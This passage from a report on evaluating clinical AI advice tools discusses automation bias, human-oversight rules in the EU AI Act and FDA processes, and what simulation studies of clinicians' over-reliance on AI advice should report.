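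The fourth criterion depends on clinicians being able to use the stated reasons to judge the advice. The Michigan experiment gives some reason to doubt that they can, because heat maps did little to offset a biased model. Written reasons may work better.

A vignette study could test the assumption for a particular product at modest cost. FDA doesn't review these products as devices, so a hospital that wants such a study would have to ask the developer or run its own. The rules may also change for generative AI, which includes chatbots. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before and after they go on sale.

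### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

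The Act does not set a maximum rate of over-reliance or require a simulation to measure it. Being aware of automation bias is also a much weaker safeguard than resisting it. A developer could give every doctor a paragraph about automation bias without knowing whether it changed their decisions. The developer could find out with a simple experiment in which all the doctors see some wrong advice, but a random half read the paragraph first.

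### What a study report should include

Published experiments don't go through a regulator's review, so readers have to judge them from the article. CONSORT, for randomised trials, and STROBE, for observational studies, are general checklists of what to report. Cheng, Kessler and colleagues extended both to simulation in 2016, in *Reporting Guidelines for Health Care Simulation Research*. Under these extensions, authors should describe how they introduced participants to the simulator, what equipment they used, where the session took place, how the scenario ran and how they debriefed participants.

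That extension predates most of the experiments on AI advice. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for trials of AI, fills some of the gaps. Under it, trials should report the algorithm's version, the expertise its users needed, how its output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of its errors. A simulation trial of an AI tool needs to follow both extensions. For written cases, the GROVE guideline by Hillen and colleagues is more relevant.

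*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026) reviews 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI, most of them meant for research rather than for use in practice. Only 24.4% covered human oversight, one of the two least common of the ten ethical principles the reviewers looked for. An author could follow many of these frameworks and still leave out what readers need to know about over-reliance.

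The most useful details are these:

| Detail | What to look for | How its absence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Case selection | Where the cases came from, who chose them and how hard they were without AI | Cases chosen to provoke disagreement with the AI can look like a normal caseload |
| AI version | The model, its date and the prompt, or a statement that researchers wrote the advice | Readers may credit a current tool with an older model's results |
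| Errors | The share of advice that was wrong, and whether it missed disease or raised false alarms | A result for obvious false alarms may pass for a result about all errors |
| Instructions | The exact words participants heard about the AI's reliability | A warning may have made people unusually careful |
| Fidelity | The equipment, time limits, interruptions and information that participants had to find for themselves | An expensive mannequin can hide the lack of time pressure |
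| Participants | Their specialty, seniority and experience with AI, and how many people declined | Results from students or AI enthusiasts may not apply to a typical ward |
| Analysis | The number of clinicians and of cases, with a method that allows for both | Thousands of decisions by ten people can look like strong evidence |

Analysis is the hardest of these to judge from a summary, so authors should at least report the results for each case separately. If a study reports only that clinicians caught planted errors 68% of the time on average, readers can't tell whether they caught one error 95% of the time and another 40% of the time.

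Ideally, authors would publish one row of data for each decision, listing the advice shown, whether it was right, the clinician's answers before and after seeing it, and code numbers for the clinician and the case. Readers could then apply their own definition of over-reliance and check the study's main figures.
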